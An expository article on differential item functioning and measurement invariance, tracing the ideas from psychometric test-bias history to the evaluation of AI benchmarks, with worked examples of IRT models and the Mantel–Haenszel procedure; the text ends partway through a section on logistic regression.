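# Differential item functioning and measurement invariance in the evaluation of machine-learning benchmarks

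## What it means for a test question to work differently for different groups

Differential item functioning, or DIF, occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Measurement invariance is the broader requirement that a test measure the same thing in the same way for every group. Both ideas come from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and researchers now apply them to the benchmarks that rank AI models. The groups may be families of models from different developers, or people and chatbots. As with a school exam, a gap in scores between groups may come from the questions rather than the ability they are meant to measure.

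### Benchmarks, items and constructs

A benchmark is a set of tasks that developers and researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task that receives its own score is an item, such as a multiple-choice question in law, a programming problem, or a purchase to complete on a shopping site. The results form a table called the response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

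Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter in an online textbook on the measurement of AI systems, gives the dimensions of dozens of such tables. The table for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The table for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are real problem reports from software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Some tables are incomplete. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from programming contests, so the older of its 72 models attempted only 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems, and 88.8% of the cells have an entry. The average scores of old and new models are therefore based on different sets of problems.

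A score of 430 out of 500 matters because readers take it as a sign of something general, such as reasoning, coding skill or factual reliability. Psychometricians call this general property the construct, and they call a test-taker's unobserved level on it the latent ability. The inference from score to construct can fail even when the scores look impeccable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The top-scoring models are those whose training data included the site. A second run of the benchmark produces almost the same ranking, but the ranking reflects memory of particular solutions.

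### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of formulas that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's latent ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. The scale's zero point is set by convention, since the probability depends only on the difference between θ and b.

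Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination, a:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, the chance of success rises from 12% one unit below the difficulty to 88% one unit above it, while with a = 0.5 it rises only from 38% to 62%. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, about 25% on a question with four options. All these models usually assume local independence, which means that once θ is fixed, success on one item carries no information about success on another. Several questions about the same reading passage can violate this assumption.

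Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that, in the one-parameter model, if two test-takers with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same item, the ratio of their odds of success is exp(θ₁ − θ₂). The item's difficulty cancels out, so the ratio is the same on every item. Any selection of items should therefore give the same comparison, apart from chance error. If the formula fits the data, a researcher could compare an old and a new model on LiveCodeBench despite the missing data. In the two-parameter model, the ratio becomes exp(a(θ₁ − θ₂)). Each item multiplies the ability gap by its own factor a, but the abler test-taker still has better odds on every item.

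Neither formula contains a term for the test-taker's group. That is an assumption, and it can be false.

### Impact and DIF

Take two groups of 100 AI models each. Group A has 80 strong models and 20 weak ones; group B has 20 strong and 80 weak. Both groups attempt two items, with these rates of success:

| Item | Group | Strong models | Weak models | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | 30% | 78% |
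| 1 | B | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| 2 | A | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| 2 | B | 70% | 10% | 22% |

Group A is 36 percentage points ahead on item 1. Psychometricians call a raw difference like this impact. Item 1 has no DIF, because models of the same strength do equally well on it whichever group they come from. The whole gap comes from the larger share of strong models in group A.

Item 2 does work differently for the two groups. A strong model from group B succeeds 70% of the time and an equally strong model from group A 90%, and weak models show the same 20-point difference. The raw gap has grown to 56 points, of which 36 come from the makeup of the groups and 20 from the item. Halpin's workshop notes, *Differential Item Functioning*, make the same general point that a gap in scores can come from a real difference in ability, from DIF, or from both at once.

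An item can also favor one group when both groups have the same raw success rate. Suppose that on another item group A's strong models again succeed 90% of the time and its weak models 30%, while group B's strong models succeed 98% of the time and its weak models 73%. Both groups then average 78%, and a researcher looking only at the averages would miss a large advantage for group B.

Real examinations show both patterns. In the course text *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyses a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male examinees. On item 8, the men's success rate was 7.6 percentage points higher, but after Briggs matched examinees on their total scores, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. On item 12, the women led by only 3.1 percentage points, but a moderate difference in their favour remained after matching.

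DIF is uniform if one group has the same advantage in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success) at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. Researchers usually call the baseline group the reference group and the group compared with it the focal group. In IRT terms, an item with uniform DIF has the same discrimination (a) in both groups but a different difficulty (b). Briggs plots an example with a = 1.2 in both groups, b = 0 for the reference group and b = 0.8 for the focal group. The two groups succeed 50% and 28% of the time at ability θ = 0, and 97% and 93% of the time at θ = 3. The gap in percentage points narrows because both curves are approaching 100%, but the gap in log-odds is 0.96 throughout. Item 2 in the table also fits the definition of uniform DIF, because the odds of success in group A are about 3.9 times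 those in group B at both levels of ability.

Briggs illustrates non-uniform DIF with a question whose difficulty is 0 for both groups but whose discrimination is 1.5 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group. At θ = −1, the focal group has a 35% chance of answering correctly and the reference group 18%. At θ = 1, the focal group has a 65% chance and the reference group 82%. If abilities in each group are distributed symmetrically around zero, these differences cancel and both groups average 50%. Briggs uses "non-uniform" only for curves that cross like this. The broader usage also includes cases where one group's advantage grows or shrinks with ability but never passes to the other group.

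### Measurement invariance

The general definition covers whole tests as well as single items. With X for the observed scores, ξ (xi) for the latent ability and g for the group, a test is measurement invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the probability distribution of the scores (the chances of all the possible results), and the vertical bar means "given". The definition says that once we know test-takers' level of ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their scores. The symbol ξ has the same role as θ in IRT. The definition is best known from Meredith's *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993). Meredith wrote it with other letters and credited it to the psychometrician Mellenbergh.

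For a single item with right and wrong answers, one number fixes the whole distribution, and the definition shrinks to

P(correct | θ, g) = P(correct | θ)

Item 1 in the table satisfies this equation because strong models have a 90% chance of success and weak models a 30% chance in both groups. Item 2 violates it because strong models have a 90% chance in one group and a 70% chance in the other. This violation is DIF. If the equation holds for all the answers on a test jointly, it also holds for each item, so one item with DIF is enough to break the test's invariance. Items without DIF guarantee an invariant test only if there is local independence within each group. Otherwise, answers to different items could be correlated differently among equally able models in the two groups, even though each item alone behaves the same.

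The definition allows the groups to differ in ability by any amount. Meredith proved that if a test is invariant, the relation between ability and scores stays the same in any subpopulation selected by group membership. In the example, strong models get item 1 right 90% of the time in every mixture of A and B. They get item 2 right 86% of the time when all 200 models are pooled, and 90% of the time when group B is left out. The apparent difficulty of an item with DIF therefore depends on which models are in the response matrix.

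Invariance always refers to a particular grouping. In Meredith's example, a test may be invariant between men and women but not once a researcher also divides each sex by age. Similarly, showing that a benchmark is invariant across AI models from different developers doesn't show that it is invariant across models of different sizes or release dates. Meredith also called invariance an idealization, useful for building theories but impossible to establish finally in practice. A study can only find a violation or fail to find one with the data at hand.

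### Groups of test-takers and versions of an item

Researchers apply these ideas to AI in two ways. One is to compare groups of test-takers on the same items, as psychologists do with people. The groups are usually model families (models that share a developer or a base model, such as Llama or Qwen), though Stanford AIMS Lab also mentions architectures and training methods, and some studies compare people with chatbots. This comparison divides the rows of the response matrix. As item 1 illustrates, the groups may differ in ability, so the researcher has to match their members on ability before drawing any conclusion about the item. The statistical tests, and the anchor items that put both groups on one scale, serve that purpose.

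The other way is to give the same models two versions of an item. A variant may be a translation, a rewording or a reordering of the answer options, and its makers intend it to test the same thing as the original. This compares one column with another, and g in the definition now stands for the version. Since every model answers both versions, both sides have the same share of strong models, and the kind of impact seen on item 1 cannot arise.

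The uncertainty is now whether both versions draw on the same ability, because the equation compares success at equal ability and a model's ability is equal on both sides only if they do. A mathematics problem in Thai, for example, also requires the model to read Thai. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has a "complete" and an "instruct" form, which present the same tasks in different prompt formats. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that the same model scores differently on the two forms and attributes this to a change in the capability being measured. The difference in scores does not establish such a change, because it would also appear if one format were simply harder for every model. A variant that is harder by the same amount for all models violates the equation in the uniform way and leaves their order intact. The evidence for a change in the construct is much stronger if scores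 drop sharply for some models but not for others of equal ability.

One study can also make both comparisons. A researcher might find that, among models of equal ability, reordering the answers lowers scores more in one model family than in another, so the effect of the version differs between groups.

### From DIF to a judgement about the item

An item with DIF need not be unfair or faulty. To see why, it helps to write down where DIF comes from. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the response of a test-taker to an item as a sum:

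Y = λθ + γN + z

Y is the response, θ is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and N is some other characteristic of the test-taker. The weights λ and γ express how strongly the item depends on θ and on N, and z is whatever is peculiar to that item. If two groups have the same θ but differ on average in N, their expected responses differ by γ times that difference. DIF therefore appears whenever the item depends on N and the groups differ in it, whatever N is.

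N may be a nuisance, as in a grading error that Stanford AIMS Lab mentions, where the scoring program treats "$7.00" and "7" as different answers. If one family of models habitually writes the dollar sign, its members will lose the point although they solved the problem. N may also be a legitimate part of the subject. Suppose a mathematics benchmark includes some geometry, and one developer trained its models on more geometry than its rivals did. Compared with other models of the same overall ability in mathematics, that developer's models will do better on the geometry items and worse on the rest. The geometry items have DIF, but geometry is part of mathematics, and the benchmark would be a poorer test without it. In an algebra benchmark, the same items would be out of place. The response matrix is the same in both cases, so whether the items belong depends on the claim that the benchmark's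 makers want to support with the scores.

Meredith argued that group differences in relatively unimportant latent variables will produce evidence of item bias. Briggs accordingly treats differential item functioning (DIF) as necessary but not sufficient for bias in an item. In his approach, statistical analysis first establishes that DIF exists and is large enough to matter, and experts then look for the reason. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the term more narrowly, for items that reward a feature irrelevant to the construct, such as a formatting convention. That definition treats all DIF as a flaw in the item, yet the exercises in the same chapter ask when DIF might reflect a genuine group difference that a benchmark ought to capture. Separating the two stages, as Briggs does, is safer because the statistics detect a difference at equal ability without identifying the variable responsible for it.

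The absence of DIF does not prove fairness either. Briggs points out that a test may be unfair even if no item is flagged, because one group may have had less opportunity to learn the material. Matching on total scores can also miss a disadvantage that affects every item, since it lowers the group's total scores too. Researchers will then pair the group's members with weaker members of the other group and mistake the disadvantage for lower ability.

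## How psychologists came to the two ideas

DIF and measurement invariance developed in separate branches of psychology. Builders of school and licensing tests studied single questions, under pressure from critics who saw class and racial bias in them. Factor analysts, who study how scores on several tests or questions rise and fall together, worked with whole sets of scores. Both branches arrived at the same condition, that group membership should make no difference to the scores of people with equal ability, and the test builders took about 25 years to reach it.

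### Early studies of item bias

*Intelligence and cultural differences* (Eells and Davis, 1951), an early large study, compared how children from different social classes answered individual questions on standard intelligence tests. The gap in success rates was widest on questions with bookish vocabulary and narrowest on those with pictures, simple drawings or everyday words. This pattern could mean that the tests rewarded a middle-class upbringing, but a gap in success rates is only impact, so it could also reflect a real difference in verbal ability.

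In the same year, Turnbull (1951) raised this problem in *Socio-Economic Status and Predictive Test Scores*, a short memorandum for the Educational Testing Service (ETS). He asked whether different groups truly differ in ability and how a test could reflect such differences accurately. He also found circular reasoning in how one group of investigators had interpreted their results. Circularity is a constant risk because investigators who assume from the start that two groups are equally able will count every gap as a fault in the question, or as a difference in ability if they instead assume that the test is fair.

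In the 1960s researchers tried to get around the problem by setting aside the overall gap and asking whether some questions departed from it. If one group is 20 points behind on every item, there is no interaction between item and group. If it is 20 points behind on most items and 40 behind on one, there is an interaction, and that one item may be biased. Cleary and Hilton (1966), in *An Investigation of Item Bias*, defined bias as this interaction. They analyzed answers to two forms of the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college admission test, from twelfth-graders in integrated high schools. They grouped the students by race and, within each race, into three socioeconomic levels. The interactions were statistically significant, as the two had expected with such large samples, but accounted for very little of the variation in the answers. Cleary and Hilton concluded that any discrimination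 in the scores was "not largely attributable to particular items, but to the test as a whole". This did not show that the test was fair, because a handicap of the same size on every question would have produced no interaction.

The method could also produce false alarms. Suppose every member of group A has ability 1, every member of group B has ability 0, and the one-parameter model from the previous section holds for both. On an item of difficulty 0, the groups succeed 73% and 50% of the time. On an item of difficulty 4, they succeed 5% and 2% of the time. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 3, which the method counts as an interaction, although neither item has DIF.

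Angoff and Ford (1971), in *Item-Race Interaction on a Test of Scholastic Aptitude*, found evidence of this effect in samples of Black and white students who took the PSAT in Georgia in 1970. The interaction became smaller when they matched the two groups on mathematics scores before studying the verbal items, and on verbal scores before studying the mathematics items, so part of it had come from the difference in performance levels. They also found moderate interactions within one race, among Black students from different cities and between those from more and less densely populated areas.

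A graphical method is also named after Angoff. The researcher converts each item's success rate in each group to a scale based on the normal curve, plots one group's values against the other's, and looks for items far from the main line. The conversion corrects most of the distortion on very easy and very hard items, but it does not correct for discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates strong from weak test-takers. If group A again has ability 1 and group B has ability 0, the groups succeed 88% and 50% of the time on an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. On an item with the same difficulty and discrimination 0.5, they succeed 62% and 50% of the time. The gap on the first item is about three times as large, so on the plot that item looks biased against group B.

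Lord (1977), in *A Study of Item Bias, Using Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, used item characteristic curves, which show the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. The researcher estimates a curve for each group, puts both on a common ability scale and compares them. If the curves coincide, the item has no DIF. Unlike raw success rates, the curves do not depend on how ability is distributed in each group. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* likewise objects that comparing raw rates works only on the "unlikely assumption" that abilities are distributed alike in the groups.

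Estimating curves takes many test-takers in both groups. In *A Method of Assessing Bias in Test Items*, Scheuneman offered an approximation that needs fewer. It sorts people into bands by their total score on a set of similar items and compares the groups within each band. Scheuneman defined an item as unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to, which is still the definition used today.

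### The Golden Rule settlement

A lawsuit then brought back the older way of comparing groups. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the Illinois licensing examination for insurance agents sued ETS, which wrote the examination, and the state's insurance director. They alleged that the examination discriminated against Black candidates and had too little to do with the job. The parties settled in November 1984. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reports that ETS paid no damages and admitted no guilt, but agreed to publish success rates by race for every question and to follow a new procedure for choosing questions over the next seven years.

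*Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989) describes the procedure in detail. Shapiro had been Golden Rule's consultant, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented it. ETS had to sort the questions in each content area into two types. A Type I question had a success rate of at least 40% among Black examinees, among white examinees and overall, and its success rates for the two races differed by no more than 15 percentage points. All other questions were Type II. Within each type, ETS had to use the questions with the smallest racial gaps first, and it could turn to Type II only when Type I ran out. The direction of the gap did not matter, so a question that favored white examinees by 5 points came before one that favored Black examinees by 10.

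Both thresholds allowed for sampling error, so with 1,000 examinees, a tenth of them Black, and an average success rate of 70%, the 15-point limit was about 20 points in practice. The general part of the life insurance examination had 50 questions in 18 major areas. ETS chose questions separately within each content area, so the procedure did not change the test's coverage of topics.

Shapiro defended the rule to Toch by saying that it only chose between questions of the same content and difficulty, and that nobody had a plausible reason to prefer the one with the larger gap. ETS's general counsel, Stanford von Mayrhauser, replied that inferring bias from different performances was "an unwarranted inferential leap". This was also the psychometricians' main objection, because the rule never compared people of equal ability. In the previous section's example, the rule would have ranked item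 1 last because of its 36-point gap, even though it had no DIF. It would have ranked the item on which both groups averaged 78% first, even though group B had a large advantage on it at equal ability.

If the groups differ in ability, for whatever reason, a question with high discrimination tends to show a larger gap than an equally difficult question with low discrimination, as the numbers above illustrate. Selecting for small gaps can therefore also remove the questions that measure best. Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, applied the procedure to SAT items and analyzed the results with item response theory. They concluded that it was ineffective at detecting biased items and might undermine the test's reliability and validity. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993),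 likewise called raw group differences a common but unacceptable definition of bias, because differences in schooling would count as faults in the test. It noted that the procedure might flag 70% of the items in a typical test, while methods that first take account of ability may flag far fewer.

Shapiro and colleagues answered that Linn and Drasgow had assumed a difference in underlying ability that nobody could demonstrate. They also pointed out a weakness in the alternative, matching examinees on total score, which uses the test to evaluate its own questions. In their example, two groups do equally well on 80 fair items, while 20 other items favor group A. A test developer who keeps the items that correlate best with the total score will tend to keep the 20 biased ones, because the total score contains the same bias. Repeating this over several editions would make the test steadily more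 biased. The argument shows that a matched comparison can fail, but comparing raw gaps cannot separate bias from ability either.

The results in Illinois were modest and disputed. In 1985, before the new test forms came in, 83% of white and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance examination. Shapiro and colleagues compared the general parts of the examinations in 1985 and 1987, allowing for education, and found that Black pass rates had risen significantly while white pass rates had barely changed. Their figures for individual life insurance questions show a smaller change, with an average racial gap of about 10.7 points on six older forms and 8.9 on three new ones. The average correlation between a question and the total score stayed at about 0.45, so the damage that Linn and Drasgow feared did not appear. But this was only a weak test of the rule, because ETS gave higher priority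 to its usual criteria, including a minimum for that correlation, and von Mayrhauser had estimated that the great majority of the existing questions already met the new standards.

The Commission reports that Gregory Anrig, the president of ETS, claimed in 1987 that the new tests had not affected the Black pass rate. His claim does not necessarily conflict with the later analysis, because both old and new forms were in use in 1986 and he could not yet have had the full results for 1987. Neither shows whether the rejected questions were biased, because a rule that picks questions with small gaps should narrow the gap in total scores whatever caused those gaps.

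Anrig also raised practical objections. If ETS followed the rule to the letter, it might have to put two questions on the same test when one gave away the answer to the other, and it could not hold back similar questions for later editions. According to the Commission, ETS came to regard the settlement as a mistake, but others wanted to extend it. A critic of the testing industry told Education Week (1985) that legislators in California, Massachusetts, New York, Texas and Wisconsin had introduced bills based on the procedure. The Commission also describes a settlement over Alabama's test for teachers that set a stricter standard, with a preferred gap of at most 5 points.

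### From item bias to differential item functioning

Outside the Illinois examination, ETS compared the success of Black and white examinees who had the same total score. Two ETS statisticians, Holland and Thayer (1988), gave this comparison its standard form in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel–Haenszel Procedure*. They used a method that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease, which compares two groups within each of several matched layers and then pools the comparisons. Shapiro and colleagues used the same statistic to analyze the Illinois pass rates, but they matched examinees on level of education, so the dispute was partly about what to match on.

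The name changed along with the method. "Bias" has a technical meaning in statistics, but in ordinary speech it is an accusation, and DIF alone does not justify one. The Commission's example is history questions about war, on which males tend to do better than females. Holland and Thayer used "differential item performance" in their title, and "differential item functioning" soon became the usual term. Holland and Wainer (1993) made it the title of their book on the field's methods and history. In one chapter, Angoff explains that the field preferred "DIF" because it was neutral.

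### Invariance in factor analysis

Factor analysts came to the problem with a different model. They usually worked with scores that can take many values, such as ratings or subtest totals, and described them with the equation

X = τ + Λξ + ε

X and ξ are again the observed scores and the latent variables, which factor analysts call factors. Λ (lambda) contains the loadings, the amounts by which each score is expected to rise when a factor rises by one unit. τ (tau) contains the intercepts, the expected scores of someone for whom ξ is 0. ε (epsilon) contains the residuals, which cover chance error and anything else specific to one score. Loadings and intercepts have close counterparts in item response theory. In the two-parameter model, a(θ − b) equals −ab + aθ, so the discrimination a acts as a loading and −ab as an intercept.

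Jöreskog (1971), in *Simultaneous Factor Analysis in Several Populations*, showed how to fit the factor model to several groups at once. A researcher can fit one model that forces a set of parameters to be equal in all groups and another that lets them differ, then test whether the first fits the data significantly worse. Jöreskog worked with variances and covariances, which carry no information about the intercepts τ. Sörbom (1974) added the group averages, which let researchers test whether the intercepts were equal across groups and estimate differences between groups on the factor itself.

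Meredith (1993) connected this work to the general definition of invariance. For people at a given level of ξ, the expected scores are τ + Λξ, and what remains is the variation in ε. If the residuals are normally distributed and uncorrelated with one another, these quantities fix the whole distribution of scores. The definition then holds exactly when the loadings, intercepts and residual variances are the same in every group. Meredith called this strict factorial invariance. The weaker conditions leading up to it now form a ladder:

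| Level | What is equal across groups | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the pattern of loadings | Which items go together, but no amounts |
| Metric | Also the sizes of the loadings, Λ | Spread on the factor, and slopes relating it to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | Group averages |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | The spread of observed scores, and individuals' scores with equal precision at equal ability |

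Configural invariance is a weak condition. Suppose five questions depend on one factor in both groups, but an extra unit of the factor adds 0.8 points to a score in group A and only 0.4 in group B. The pattern is the same, but a 0.4-point difference represents half a unit of the factor between two members of group A and a whole unit between two members of group B. Metric invariance rules this out. When it holds, a researcher can ask, for instance, whether another year of schooling goes with the same increase in the factor in both groups.

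Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well. Suppose an item's score is 0.5 + 0.8ξ + ε in group A and 0.3 + 0.8ξ + ε in group B. If both groups have an average ξ of 0, they are equally able, but their average scores are 0.5 and 0.3. A researcher who wrongly assumes scalar invariance will divide the difference of 0.2 by the loading of 0.8 and report that group B is a quarter of a unit less able. The same assumption would hide a real difference if group B's average ability were 0.25 higher, because both groups would then average 0.5. In the terms of the previous section, this item has uniform DIF.

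Suppose that all the items have the same loading of 0.8, and that all the intercepts are 0.2 lower in group B. The data will be the same as if the intercepts were equal and group B's average ability were 0.25 lower. No analysis of these answers can distinguish the two situations, so evidence about a handicap that affects every question has to come from outside the test. The same problem arises for Cleary and Hilton's remark about the test as a whole and for Shapiro and colleagues' objection to matching.

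Researchers test the levels of invariance one at a time, from weakest to strictest, and check how much the model's fit worsens at each step. With large samples, a significance test will reject invariance over even a trivial difference in loadings or intercepts, so many researchers also use a rule from Cheung and Rensvold (2002). Under this rule, a level of invariance is doubtful if the comparative fit index, a measure of fit on which 1 is the best value, drops by more than 0.01. Researchers have applied the same steps to questionnaires answered by both people and language models.

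Roger Millsap, Meredith's former doctoral student at Berkeley, examined how invariance relates to prediction. This mattered because, according to the Commission, most testing experts preferred to call a test biased if the same score predicts different performance, at work or in college, for different groups. Millsap (1997) showed in *Invariance in Measurement and Prediction* that invariance and equal prediction generally conflict when the groups differ in average ability.

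For example, suppose a test and a later measure of performance each equal ability plus independent error, with no bias in either, and ability accounts for 80% of the variance in test scores within each group. Group A's average ability is 0 and group B's is −1. Among people who score 0 on the test, the expected performance is 0 in group A and −0.2 in group B, because a score of 0 is above average for group B and so is probably due partly to good luck. The predictions differ although both measures are invariant. Unequal prediction therefore does not establish a failure of invariance, and such a failure can exist even when prediction is equal.

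### Partial invariance

Full scalar invariance often fails, especially with many items or many groups. Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén (1989), in *Testing for the Equivalence of Factor Covariance and Mean Structures*, argued that researchers were wrong to give up at that point. Using data on the self-concept of high-school students in lower and higher academic tracks, they showed how to let the few deviant loadings or intercepts differ between the groups while holding the others equal. The items whose loadings and intercepts are held equal link the two groups' scales, so the researcher can still compare the groups' averages on the factor.

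Suppose two groups are equally able, and three items each have a loading of 0.8 in both groups. Item 1 has an intercept of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, while items 2 and 3 have equal intercepts. If the researcher constrains each item's intercept to be equal across groups, the lower scores on item 1 will make group B look less able, by about 0.08 units if the three items have equal weight. If the researcher lets item 1's intercept differ, the comparison depends on items 2 and 3 and correctly shows no difference. Item 1 still helps to measure individuals within each group but no longer affects the comparison of averages.

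The method works only if the researcher frees the right item. If the researcher instead takes item 1 as the fixed point, group B appears to be 0.25 units less able, and items 2 and 3 appear to favor it by 0.2 points each, even though the scores have not changed. Most researchers would choose the version with one deviant item over the version with two because they assume that deviant items are in the minority, but they cannot confirm this assumption about the test from the scores. Partial invariance also does not correct a plain total, so anyone who adds up the three scores will still find group B 0.2 points behind.

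### Are the requirements too strict?

The sharpest recent dispute about these standards concerns international surveys, which compare values and attitudes across dozens of countries and rarely achieve scalar invariance. Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argued that a failed test is often weak evidence that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They attributed such failures to a mathematical effect of scales with fixed end points. When nearly everyone in a country chooses answers close to one end, the answers vary little, which lowers the correlations between questions and therefore the loadings.

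The effect can be seen with yes-or-no questions. If half the people in one country agree with each of two statements, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. If 95% agree with one statement and 80% with the other, it cannot exceed about 0.46, even if everyone understands both statements perfectly. Constructs on which countries hardly differ therefore tend to do better on invariance tests, although constructs on which countries differ widely are more interesting to compare. Welzel and colleagues preferred to judge a measure by how it relates to other variables. They regard a values index as valid, whether or not it passes the tests, if countries' averages on it correlate with their institutions and level of development as theory predicts. They also argued that such an index can combine separate components, which then need not correlate in the same way everywhere.

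Meuleman and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already allow for answers that bunch at the end of a scale. They also found too little theoretical support for treating values as combinations of components. Their most important objection was that a correlation between countries' scores and some outside variable supports a measure only if the scores are comparable, which is the point at issue. Suppose two groups of countries, one rich and one poor, hold the same values, but people in the rich countries tend to answer 0.2 points higher. The index will correlate with wealth, and a researcher whose theory predicts that correlation will mistake the answering habit for confirmation.

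Welzel and colleagues' arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason to distrust a failed test when the researcher has fitted a straight-line model to answers that pile up at one end. It is a weaker objection to invariance itself, because the curves of item response theory flatten near 0% and 100%, so a gap in percentage points can shrink near the ceiling without violating invariance. Meuleman and colleagues have the better case on the use of outside evidence, since a shifted intercept can create the expected correlation as easily as it can destroy it. But a statistically significant violation may be too small to change a comparison. In the three-item example, forcing the deviant intercept to be equal moved the estimated difference between the groups by 0.08 units. That would matter if the groups were 0.1 units apart, but hardly at all if they were a full unit apart.

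## How a single question is tested

To find DIF in an item, a researcher has to show that equally able test-takers from two groups perform differently on it by more than chance, and that the difference is large enough to matter. Two common methods, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure and logistic regression, match test-takers on their total scores. A third fits an IRT model in each group and compares the item's difficulty and discrimination. All three rely on other items that the researcher assumes are fair, so the result can be wrong if some of those items have DIF themselves.

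### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

The researcher sorts test-takers into bands by total score, often with a separate band for every possible score, and treats the members of a band as equally able. For the item under study, the researcher then draws up a two-by-two table in each band. These are the tables for an invented item with 80 test-takers and two bands:

| Band | Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
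| Low | Reference | 10 | 10 |
| Low | Focal | 5 | 15 |
| High | Reference | 16 | 4 |
| High | Focal | 12 | 8 |

In the low band, the odds of success are 10 to 10 in the reference group and 5 to 15 in the focal group, which gives an odds ratio of 3. In the high band the odds ratio is 2.67. The procedure combines the bands into a single ratio, α (alpha):

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

For each band, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the reference group, C and D are the corresponding numbers in the focal group, and N is the total number of people. Σ is the sum over all bands. The numerator here is 3.75 + 3.20 and the denominator is 1.25 + 1.20, so α is about 2.84. If the item had no DIF, α would be close to 1.

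ETS converts α to the scale on which it expresses the difficulty of its questions:

Δ = −2.35 ln α

The natural logarithm (ln) puts an item without DIF at 0 and makes equal advantages the same size whichever group they favor. For the invented item, Δ (delta) is about −2.45, and the minus sign means the item is harder for the focal group. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, convert such values into chances of success. Where the reference group has a 50% chance, an equally able focal group has about a 39% chance if Δ is −1 and 35% if it is −1.5. By the same calculation, the focal group has about a 26% chance on the invented item.

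A difference of this size could still be due to chance, so the procedure includes a significance test. If group made no difference, the reference group would be expected to have 7.5 right answers in the low band and 14 in the high band, or 21.5 in total. It has 26, an excess of 4.5. The test subtracts 0.5 from the excess (a "continuity correction", used because counts are whole numbers), squares the result, and divides it by the variance expected from chance, here 4.56. This gives a chi-square of about 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a chi-square of 3.84.

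ETS uses both size and significance to sort items into three categories, which Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, defines as follows:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A | Δ is not significantly different from 0, or its size is below 1 |
| B | All other items |
| C | The size of Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1 |

People usually call categories A, B and C negligible, moderate and large. The invented item is well past the size threshold for C, but it belongs in A because its Δ is not significantly different from 0. Lertap 5's *DIF*, a page from the manual of a test-analysis program, gives the same rule, and the program would print "A (neg.)" next to this item. A reader who saw only the label would conclude that the item works the same way in both groups, but the groups were too small to show whether it does.

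If every cell had ten times as many people, α and Δ would stay the same, but the chi-square would rise to about 44 and the item would fall in category C. With the original 80 people, the item moves to category B if the researcher leaves out the continuity correction, because the chi-square is then 4.4 and the p-value is 0.035.

The same thing happens with real data. *DIF detection*, a short note on a comparison by Schulz and colleagues (1989), reports that the Mantel–Haenszel procedure found DIF between males and females with 1,000 people in each group, but not after the researchers cut the groups at random to 100. A method based on the Rasch model still detected it. Small groups also make false alarms look large. In simulations by Cichrová and colleagues with sample sizes of 200 or less, about 4% of the items without DIF were flagged as significant and large, because only a large apparent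 difference can reach significance in a small sample. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers the minimum sample sizes that ETS sets for DIF analysis. Sample size is a serious obstacle for AI benchmarks, since often only a few dozen models have been tested on them.

### Logistic regression

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. Suppose that on another item the reference group gets 5 of 20 right in the low band and 15 of 20 in the high band, while the focal group gets 10 of 20 in both. The odds ratio is 1/3 in the low band and 3 in the high band. The combined α is 1 and Δ is 0, although the item strongly favors the focal group in the low band and the reference group in the high band.

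Swaminathan and Rogers (1990) proposed a regression that can detect both kinds of DIF. It predicts the log-odds of success on the item:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is ability, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. Researchers usually substitute the total score for θ. β₁ is the rate at which the log-odds of a correct answer rise with ability. β₂ is the focal group's advantage or disadvantage at equal ability, and β₃, the interaction term, is the change in that advantage or disadvantage per unit of ability.

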